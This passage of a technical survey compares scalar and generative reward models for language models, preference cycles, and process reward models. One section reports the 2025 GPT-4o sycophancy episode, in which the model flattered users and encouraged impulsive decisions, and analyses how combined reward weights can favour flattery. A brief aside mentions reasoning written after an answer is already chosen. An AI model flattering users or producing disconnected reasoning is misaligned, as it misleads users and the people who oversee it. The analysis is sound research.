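They also trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry model from the same Gemma base. The two middle rows of the table come from PPE, a benchmark with one part based on human preferences and another that pairs a correct response with an incorrect one.

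| Benchmark | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE, right answers | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

The generative model has the higher average, but the scalar model scores higher on both halves of PPE, even when the generative model writes 32 critiques. The scalar model's low RMB score comes mostly from the harmlessness questions. The comparison slightly favours the generative model because it had the extra instruction data.

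The scalar model's lead on the right-answer pairs is surprising, since working through a problem should help most on these tasks. On pairs of programs, DeepSeek-GRM was right 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while the scalar model was right 68.8% of the time. When the researchers showed DeepSeek-GRM a correct answer, its accuracy on the right-answer pairs rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. It could compare a response with a known solution but usually couldn't find the solution itself, so its reasoning limited the quality of its critiques.

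### RM-R1: solving the problem first

RM-R1 addresses this weakness by first deciding whether a prompt is a chat task or a reasoning task. For chat, it writes a list of weighted criteria and compares the two responses against them. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and then checks both responses against its solution.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned general-purpose Qwen 2.5 models on about 8,700 example judgments written by stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then trained them with reinforcement learning, giving +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. For the 32-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning alone raised the RewardBench average from 85.8 to 89.5. Adding the criteria, the sorting of prompts and the example judgments raised it to 91.4.

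The most informative experiment in the RM-R1 paper compares RM-R1 with a copy of the same 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same preference data to name the better response without reasoning first.

| Trained to | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Reason, then answer | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

Reasoning made almost no difference on RewardBench but a large difference on RMB. The model that answers immediately reads both responses together and outputs a choice, so it is not a scalar reward model, but the test does isolate the effect of writing before answering.

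People can also inspect a critique more easily than a bare score, though a correct verdict can rest on a wrong reason. In one of the team's examples, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gives accuracy the most weight and correctly rejects a response that lists doubtful skin lesions. But its critique also treats vision loss as atypical of the disease, when retinal damage is a well-known complication.

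### A second look at the response

*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a judge that considers every quality at once examines none closely. Its method, Branch-and-Rethink, splits the judgment into two turns. In the first, the model picks a few of nine possible criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each response. In the second, it rereads the responses with those problems in mind and chooses a winner. On RM-Bench, the model picked an average of 2.5 criteria per pair of responses.

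Training rewards only the outcome. A correct verdict scores 0, a wrong one scores −10, and a badly formatted judgment scores −100. Without the format penalty, the model learned to skip the reasoning and just give an answer.

Branch-and-Rethink's results are the strongest evidence for generative reward models in this period. On RM-Bench, where misleading styles can hide small but important differences, it scored 85.9 with 14 billion parameters and 85.0 with 8 billion. INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, scored 70.9. A second reading aimed at likely errors should help a model catch subtle errors it missed on the first, and removing the second turn lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's RMB score by 3.7 points.

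Versions trained to reread more, with three or four turns instead of two, did worse on all three benchmarks. Jiao and colleagues suspect that the extra turns led the model to find errors that weren't there.

### Why scores from different training data settle little

Skywork-Reward-V2, a plain scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 92.8 on the same benchmark. It was trained on 26 million curated pairs, while Branch-and-Rethink was trained on four much smaller public datasets. Branch-and-Rethink scored 15 points higher than INF-ORM but 7 points lower than Skywork-Reward-V2, so neither comparison alone shows how writing a critique first affects the score.

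The base language model also matters. *Skill-RM* lists the 8-billion-parameter Skywork models at 92.8 for the Llama version and 82.6 for the Qwen3 version. Branch-and-Rethink's 8-billion-parameter version, also built on Qwen3, scored 85.0, which is 2.4 points above the scalar model with the same base, despite having far less training data. Using the same base makes the comparison better, but the training data still differ.

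The same table lists INF-ORM at 75.4 on RM-Bench, 4.5 points higher than the Branch-and-Rethink paper does. It also lists the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which was not trained as a reward model, at 89.8. Newer language models are better judges even before reward-model training, so comparing a generative model from one year with a scalar model from another does not isolate the effect of the method.

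Writing a critique is also not enough to make a weak judge good. On IF-RewardBench, the generative models RM-R1 and RRM-32B, both with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.052 and 0.072, below the Skywork model's 0.133. Qwen3.5, prompted as a judge, scored 0.411.

### LatentRM: one base model, one dataset

A fair test has to hold the base model and the data fixed. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai et al., 2026) does this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 43,201 training examples covering general chat, maths, science and code, safety, and responses designed to fool judges. Each example has a prompt and two to eight ranked responses.

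They trained four reward models:

- **Scalar:** reads one response at a time and returns a number.
- **Generative:** reads all the responses together, writes criteria and a critique, and then writes a score from 0.0 to 10.0 for each response. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the written scores rank the responses correctly.
- **Multitask:** writes a critique in the same way and for the same reward, but a second copy of the network reads the responses and the critique and computes the final scores.
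- **LatentRM:** has the same two networks as the multitask model, but rewards the writer only for critiques that help the second network score well.

In the last two models, the second network computes its score at the position just before the writer's own score, using the same kind of final layer as an ordinary scalar model.

For rankings of more than two responses, Lee and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The best response is chosen from all of them, the second-best from those left, and so on, each with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

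e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

With only two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model again.

LatentRM trains both networks to maximise the average of log P(correct ranking | responses, critique) over the writer's critiques. The scoring network learns by supervised training, and the writer learns by reinforcement learning with this log probability as its reward. The writer produces eight critiques for each prompt, and training makes a critique more likely if its reward is above the average of the eight.

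Suppose, for simplicity, that the writer produces two critiques. After reading the first, the scoring network gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.9, and after the second, 0.5. The rewards are the logs of these probabilities, −0.11 and −0.69, and their average is −0.40. Training therefore makes the first critique more likely, with a weight of +0.29, and the second less likely, with a weight of −0.29. The scores in the writer's own text don't directly affect these updates. A multitask writer, by contrast, loses reward for a useful critique that ends in badly ordered scores.

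### Results on familiar and unfamiliar data

The first column of results gives Kendall's rank correlation on held-out examples from the same sources as the training data. This is the share of response pairs the model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.673 means that the model orders about 84% of pairs correctly. The other two columns give pairwise accuracy on benchmarks the models had not trained on.

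| Reward model | Familiar data | RM-Bench | PPE, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Generative | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Multitask | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

On familiar data, the scalar model clearly beat the generative one in all five subject areas. It also had the best safety score of any model, 0.929 against LatentRM's 0.850, perhaps because choosing between a refusal and a harmful answer doesn't need much deliberation.

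The order reversed on RM-Bench, where the generative model led by almost six points. Most of that lead came from maths, where it scored 90.9% against 71.1%. On code, no model was more than two points ahead of the scalar one. The scalar model had evidently learned to rely on style. It was slightly better than LatentRM on pairs where style points towards the better response (86.7% against 83.5%) but much worse where style points the other way (61.6% against 81.3%).

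Results on PPE were more mixed. LatentRM beat the scalar model on maths (92.7% against 76.1%) and graduate-level science (70.0% against 58.4%). But on instructions with exact constraints, the scalar model scored 64.1% and every model that wrote a critique scored below 57%. The generative model was also right on only 50.0% of the code pairs, against the scalar model's 59.5%. DeepSeek's experiment found the same weakness on code and exact instructions with a different base model, so it is probably not an accident of one training run. The two experiments differed on maths, where Gemma's critiques did worse than the scalar model and those of the newer Qwen3 did much better.

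Some features of the experiment may exaggerate the benefit of writing. Before training, Lee and colleagues discarded the 40% of examples that small networks could predict most easily from surface features such as word statistics. They did this to remove misleading patterns, but it also removed cases that a scalar model finds easy from both the training and test sets. The three models that write also read all the responses side by side, which the scalar model cannot do. On PPE, for example, they could detect that most responses to a maths question reach the same answer.

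The RM-R1 experiment helps with the second problem. Its control model also read both responses together, but scored 3.8 points lower on average than the model that reasoned first. Comparing responses side by side therefore doesn't account for the whole gain, at least in that setting.

### The form of the output and the work before it

The label "scalar versus generative" combines two choices, the form of the output (a number from a final layer or a verdict in words) and how much computation comes before it. A scalar score can follow a long written analysis, as it does in Themis and LatentRM, and a model can give a verdict in words with no analysis, as RM-R1's control did.

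Comparing the multitask model with the other two gives separate estimates of how much the final layer and the critique help. The generative model learns to write critiques for the same reward as the multitask model, but writes its score instead of computing it with a final layer, which is the main difference between them. Using the final layer raised the correlation on familiar data from 0.588 to 0.706 and accuracy on PPE from 64.0% to 71.9%, but barely changed accuracy on RM-Bench. The scalar model differs from the multitask model mainly in that it doesn't write a critique before scoring. Writing one added 0.033 to the correlation and about six points on each benchmark.

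A final layer can learn the labellers' preferences directly from the training loss and express small differences that a score such as 7.5 cannot. A critique helps with errors that take some reasoning to find. However, the multitask model and LatentRM have twice as many parameters as the others because they use two copies of the network, which may account for part of their lead.

Training the writer and scorer towards the same goal, which is LatentRM's main innovation, added much less. The gains over the multitask model were 0.006 on familiar data, 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, so gaps this small could be due to chance. Still, there is some evidence that the method works as intended. When the writer's own scores misranked the responses, LatentRM's scoring network often corrected the ranking, and the multitask model's did so much less.

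### Results in reinforcement learning

The team then used each reward model to train a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. A stronger language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, compared the policies' answers to 200 test prompts from each of the five sources, with an adjustment for length. The policy trained with LatentRM won 56.9% of comparisons against the starting policy and 58.5% against the policy trained with the scalar model. It also wrote the shortest answers of the trained policies. Since it won more often against the scalar-trained policy than against the starting policy, training with the scalar model may have made the policy worse.

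LatentRM's policy won 51.5% of comparisons against the policy trained with the generative model and 52.0% against the one trained with the multitask model. With about 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is roughly 1.6 points, so these results are close to a tie. The generative model had the lowest correlation on familiar data but produced nearly as good a policy as LatentRM, while the scalar model had a much higher correlation but produced a clearly worse policy.

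### Why good rankings can make poor rewards

A month later, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *RRC* that generative models helped reinforcement learning less than their rankings suggested. They trained a scalar and a generative model on the same 40,500 preference pairs, and the generative model was much better at choosing between responses. But when they used 3-billion-parameter versions to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval was 31.4% with the generative model and 30.5% with the scalar one.

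The generative model in this experiment reads two responses and names the better one, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. The usual solution is to compare each new response with a reference response and use the probability that the model names the new one as the reward. Once the model has written a critique, though, that probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1, because the critique has already determined the choice. In a related model that judged single responses, the team found that only 11.7% of the probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9.

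This discards most of the ranking. GRPO, the algorithm used to train the policy, samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one by how far it scores above or below the group's average. If five of eight responses beat the reference, all five get a reward near 1, and the policy learns nothing about which of them is best.

The remedy is to reward each response for the comparisons it wins. In one version of RRC, the model compares every pair in the group, which takes 28 comparisons for eight responses, and a response's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats. The judgments can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the team repeats each comparison, accepts the most lopsided results first and ignores any later result that would complete a cycle. In the other version, the model compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses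 that a reference policy wrote in advance.

The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers. The percentages are win rates against a fixed set of answers, judged by GPT-5, and the times are for the whole training run.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 33.2% | 8.2 hours |
| Generative model, probability | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
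| Generative model, wins within the group | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| Generative model, wins against anchors | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins against anchors, majority of eight votes | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. With the smaller reward models, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judgments as RRC and averaged them. The policy reached 30.1%, compared with 36.4% when they counted wins within the group.

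They argue that counting wins also shows how much better one response is than another, but this isn't true when the responses in a group are compared with each other. If the verdicts are consistent, the eight responses always get 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whether they are almost identical or very different. Anchors can show something about the size of a gap, since two similar responses may beat the same number of anchors. That may be one reason anchors usually did slightly better, although the researchers credit the stability of a fixed reference.

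The experiment also lacks a useful control, a policy trained on scalar scores converted to ranks. Scores can easily be converted this way, and if that improved the scalar-trained policy too, part of RRC's gain would come from using ranks and not from the critiques. LatentRM offers a different way around the problem by keeping the critique and computing a finely graded score afterwards.

### What a critique costs

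Jiao and colleagues timed a single judgment on two high-end GPUs:

| Reward model | Type | Seconds per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | Scalar | 0.015 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | Scalar | 0.25 |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | Generative | 5.1 |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 8 billion parameters | Generative | 9.5 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion parameters | Generative | 10.3 |
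| Branch-and-Rethink, 14 billion parameters | Generative | 15.9 |

At 7 billion parameters, the generative model took 340 times as long as the scalar one. The 14-billion-parameter Branch-and-Rethink model took 64 times as long as a scalar model five times its size. Sampling 32 critiques, as DeepSeek did, multiplies the computation by 32, though they can be generated in parallel.

The delay in training is much smaller, because generating the policy's responses and updating its weights also take time and many judgments can run in parallel. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the reward model on eight GPUs and overlapped the judging with the policy's training. Without extra votes, the complete run took 28% to 61% longer than with a scalar model. Anchors reduce the number of comparisons only if there are fewer than half as many anchors as responses in a group. Eight anchors and eight responses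 require 64 comparisons instead of 28, so the shorter training time in the table must have another cause.

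## Preferences that one score cannot represent

When RRC's judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the method discards the least certain of the three judgments. A scalar reward model cannot produce such a cycle. If people's preferences form cycles, or if people disagree with one another, no scalar model can match all their preferences, whatever its size or training data.

### No three numbers fit a cycle

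A scalar reward model that matches a preference for A over B and for B over C must assign r(A) > r(B) > r(C), so it cannot also match a preference for C over A.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two-thirds of people take the winning side of every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds preference needs a score gap of log 2, or 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle should add up to 2.08. But for any three numbers,

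(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

A scalar model does best here by scoring all three responses equally, which predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a model that predicts the true preference probabilities. The difference is small because the preferences are mild.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can match the majority's choices if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also proves that, under its assumptions about how people's rankings vary,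 at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. One cycle among thousands of responses may do little harm, though, so in practice it matters how common and how strong cycles are.

### Giving each response a vector

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that gives each response a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, A has two numbers (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂). The model compares them with

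s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

and predicts that a share σ(s(A, B)) of people prefer A. Swapping A and B changes the sign of s and nothing else, a property called antisymmetry. The predicted preferences for A over B and for B over A therefore always add up to 100%.

This formula can represent a cycle. Let A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), three vectors 120° apart.

| Comparison | Calculation | s | Implied preference |
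|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) | 0.87 | 70% |
| B over C | (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) | 0.87 | 70% |
| C over A | (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 | 0.87 | 70% |

The full model also learns a multiplier that depends on the prompt and can make cycles stronger or weaker. A multiplier of 2.5 would turn these 70% preferences into 90% ones. Longer vectors contain several pairs of numbers, and the model adds up their results.

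The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the second number is always 1. With A = (r(A), 1) and B = (r(B), 1), the formula gives r(A) × 1 − 1 × r(B), which is the ordinary score gap. Like a scalar model, the general model processes each response only once, so it avoids the 28 judgments that RRC's judge needs to compare every pair among eight responses.

When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response. Zhang and colleagues reward each response with its average s against other responses from the same policy. If the policy mostly writes A, then C earns the highest reward, and as C becomes common, B earns the highest reward instead. The policy is in balance when it writes each response a third of the time.

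The two-number version cannot always represent a response that beats all the others. Suppose a fourth response, D, is better than A, B and C. The model lets D beat only the responses whose arrows lie within half a turn anticlockwise of its own, and three arrows 120° apart never fit into half a turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer vectors ease the problem but do not remove it. For any fixed length, there is a cycle for which no vector beats every member. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score gap, r(A) − r(B), to the vector comparison, so D can beat every other response if r(D) is high enough.

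### Does the extra flexibility help?

Zhang and colleagues first tested their model on four small datasets of cyclic preferences. They made each cycle by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. The general preference model predicted every test comparison correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model scored between 50% and 63%. No scalar model could have scored above 67%, because a consistent ranking matches at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but because the researchers constructed them, it doesn't show how often cycles occur in ordinary preference data.

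Results on ordinary benchmarks are less favourable. The table shows results for reward models trained on Skywork's first curated dataset of about 80,000 pairs. The general and hybrid columns show the best result among the vector lengths tested.

| Benchmark and base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 74.9 | 82.3 | Not tested here |
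| RewardBench, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 90.6 | 91.9 | Not tested here |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The largest gain, with the small Gemma model on RewardBench, cannot come from representing cycles in the test, because that benchmark compares only two responses to each prompt. The extra numbers may have helped the small model learn. Skywork's scalar model, trained on the same data from a Llama of the same size, scored 93.1, so the effect of the training recipe is larger than the 1.3-point gain with Llama.

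The hybrid's 0.85-point lead on RewardBench 2 could also be due to chance. Each average has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, although the errors partly cancel when two models answer the same prompts. Huang and colleagues emphasise the ties domain, where the hybrid scored 74.5% and the Bradley–Terry model 73.5%, but that is a difference of one prompt out of 102.

Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained with a general preference model and with a Bradley–Terry reward model 12 times, varying the reward model's size, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the number of training rounds. The general preference policies had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval in all 12 comparisons, but in only two when the benchmark adjusted for length. In one comparison, their responses averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the Bradley–Terry policy, so longer responses accounted for much of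 the apparent gain.

### How common are cycles?

Few studies have directly measured cycles (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) in human judgments of language model responses. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) looked for cycles in data on elections, games and jokes. In the strongest cycle under its fitted model, the weakest of the three preferences had a probability of only 59%.

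Most recent measurements are of language models acting as judges. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of all possible triples formed a cycle. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on two public preference datasets.

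Noise alone creates cycles, so these rates do not prove that the underlying preferences are cyclic. A judge who flips a coin for every pair produces a cycle in 25% of triples. Even if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, when three responses score 2, 1 and 0 and each pair gets one independent vote, the votes form a cycle 13% of the time.

Gupta and Kumar's results also point towards noise. They used an algorithm to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts, and it agreed with human ratings no better than simple win rates did. However, the cycles were unevenly spread. Depending on the judge and the criterion, between a third and two-thirds of documents had at least one cycle, and one judge produced cycles in 30% of the triples for a single document. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a 2% rate gives about one cycle per document on average.

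A scalar model loses little accuracy when preference cycles are weak. If each preference in a three-way cycle is 59%, a model that represents the cycle matches 59% of votes. A scalar model can order only two of the three pairs correctly, so it matches (59 + 59 + 41) / 3 = 53%. If 15% of triples were cycles of this strength, the scalar model would lose roughly one percentage point of accuracy overall.

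Dong and colleagues argue that more detailed representations can make the problem worse. A model that represents two responses identically must score them equally, which hides any cycle they belong to. Distinguishing them exposes cycles that the scores cannot fit. In tests on jokes, types of sushi and chatbot responses, adding features reduced the loss from confusing responses but increased the loss from cycles. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. However, a richer model can always match a simpler model's scores, so its lowest achievable loss on the same data cannot be higher. Where the total rose, the cause was probably the way the researchers fitted the scores.

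### Averaging over people

Disagreement between people is a problem for a scalar reward even when their preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a user asks how a vaccine works, and there are three responses: a technical one (A), one in plain language (B) and a two-line summary (C). Biologists make up 60% of readers. They slightly prefer A to B and put C last. The other 40% cannot follow A, so they rank B first, C second and A last.

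| Pair | Share preferring the first response |
|---|---|
| A or B | 60% |
| A or C | 60% |
| B or C | 100% |

If the training data contains only A–B pairs, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives A a higher score than B by log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. If the data contains equal numbers of all three pairs, B scores higher by about 0.3, which implies that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. The two scores are equal when A–B pairs make up half of the data. The fitted order therefore depends on which comparisons the developers collected, even when people's preferences stay the same.

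Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. With equal numbers of each pair, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. A scalar reward model therefore scores B above A, even though most people prefer A to B, because the loss fits each response's total share of wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when every pair is equally likely, the fitted scores rank responses by their average share of wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

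In RLHF, the response pairs come from the policies in use when the data is collected. As policies improve, weak responses such as C disappear from new data, and A could then score higher than B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar five-voter example in which adding an irrelevant third option changes which response gets the highest reward.

The Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. If the biologists pretended to prefer C to B, then B would win only 40% of its comparisons against each rival, and A would come first with 60%.

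Both orders in the vaccine example are defensible, because a majority prefers A but the minority loses much more from it. Binary labels don't record how much each group gains or loses, and C helps only because it shows that the minority would take almost anything over A. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of the students come from wealthier families and mildly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to score that information low, and the students who need it lose out. The researchers prove that no method that sees only comparisons, however many, can always recover which response has the higher average value.

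Their own method can at least detect the disagreement. It learns a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number, so a response favored in half the data and rejected in the other half gets a wide range. In one version, the model gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's data, which mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

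| Reward model | Training data | Favours the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each response by the low end of its range roughly halved the standard model's failure rate but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The improvement came from combining conflicting judgments more cautiously. The low end of a range is still one number per response, so the final ranking was as strictly ordered as before.

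### Preferences stated in the prompt

When people want different things, another approach is to describe each user's preferences in the prompt. A scalar reward model can then give the same response a high score for one user and a low score for another. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested how well 24 reward model configurations do this.

The benchmark has 1,097 items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each item, language models answered the same request in four clearly different styles, varying features such as formality, length and technicality. Models then wrote a prompt for each response, designed to make it the best of the four. In an item about armed robbery, a short, formal response is meant to be the best response to a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one to a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also comes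 in two paraphrases, to check whether a model ranks the four responses in the same order when only the wording changes.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion parameters (scalar) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, ranking all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
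| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, scoring one at a time | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |

A scalar model has the highest pairwise accuracy and a generative model has the highest best-of-four accuracy, but the two are practically tied on both measures. The scalar model is far more consistent. The generative model has to write out one of 24 possible orders in a single answer, and a change in wording can easily make it give a different order.

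Each prompt states what its user wants, so a scalar model that matched every response to the right prompt would score 100%. The low scores are therefore not evidence that one number cannot represent diverse preferences. The models do poorly at reading the request and noticing whether the style fits it, much as they do with exact instructions. Some of the errors may also reflect debatable labels, because language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, people inspected only a fifth of the items, and Zhou and Li give no human score for comparison.

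A reward model can only guess at a preference that the prompt leaves out. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a response that meets a particular user's stated needs with one that deliberately ignores them, and it tests most models without showing them the user's profile. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% in its strongest subject area, and scalar models ranged from 48.5% to 75.0%.

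Accuracy well above 50% without any information about the user suggests that the preferred responses were also better in general. Human ratings support this, since preferred responses to questions on society and culture averaged 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and rejected ones averaged 4.30. A model that doesn't know who is asking cannot predict the personal part of a preference, whether it returns one number or many. This may also be one reason why more forum votes did not improve WorldPM's results on subjective tests.

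### Flattery in GPT-4o

A single score can also fail when developers combine several signals to produce it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two explanations.

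In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May) explained that OpenAI scores each response during reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that the weight of each signal shapes the model's final behaviour. The April update had added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

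OpenAI did not publish its weights or its formula, but a simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the signal from users' ratings scores the same answers 0.2 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
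| 1 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

The main signal gives the same scores in every row, but the policy learns from differences in the total score, and the new signal cancels more of the candid answer's lead as its weight grows. At a weight of 1, training pushes the policy towards flattery. On prompts where the main signal hardly distinguishes the two answers, a small weight is enough to do this. If the main signal's gap were 0.05 instead of 0.6, a weight of 0.1 on users' ratings would already put the flattering answer ahead.

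OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, as one would expect if people like flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' impression. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

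The episode is good evidence that when signals are added together, a gain on one can offset a loss on another, and that you can't tell from the total when this is happening. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal in particular, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own and that the combination may have caused the problem. OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

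Despite the episode, a single score could still represent a preference for candour. In the example, any weight below 0.86 ranks the candid answer first. Developers could also keep the signals separate and reject every response that falls below a minimum for honesty, so that popularity could not compensate for dishonesty. That rule would still sort responses into one consistent order, but it would work only if the honesty signal detected flattery.

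## Scoring the steps of a solution

Whether one number per solution is enough to teach a policy to reason well depends on what good reasoning requires beyond a right answer.

A reward for the final answer does not directly test three properties that the steps of a solution should have. Each step should be valid, meaning that it is true or follows from what came before. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the step is invalid and would give the wrong answer for almost any other fraction. The steps should also influence the answer, since a model can settle on an answer immediately and then write reasoning that has no effect on it. Finally, a reader should be able to check the reasoning, which is impossible if the whole solution is "solving the equations gives 7".

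### Training on step labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two on grade-school maths problems. Outcome reward models learned from whether the final answer was right. For process reward models, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, and every step from there on counted as incorrect.

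Policies trained on final answers alone gave the wrong answer 23.5% of the time, compared with 22.3% for policies trained to imitate human-written solutions, which the team counted as another kind of process feedback. The gap in reasoning mistakes was larger. Among solutions with right answers, 12.4% of those from the best policy trained directly on final answers contained a mistake, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. These rates are rough, because each comes from 200 solutions and the raters often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both raters saw gives 2.1% and 0.5%, and counting mistakes that at least one rater saw gives 22.8% and 7.1%.

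An outcome reward model closed much of this gap. Training a policy against its scores instead of the final answers lowered the rate of flawed reasoning to 5.5%. The scores agreed better with the annotators' step labels than with the final-answer labels the reward model was trained on. This may be because spotting a bad step is the easiest way to predict a wrong answer on simple problems. Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might be specific to their dataset.

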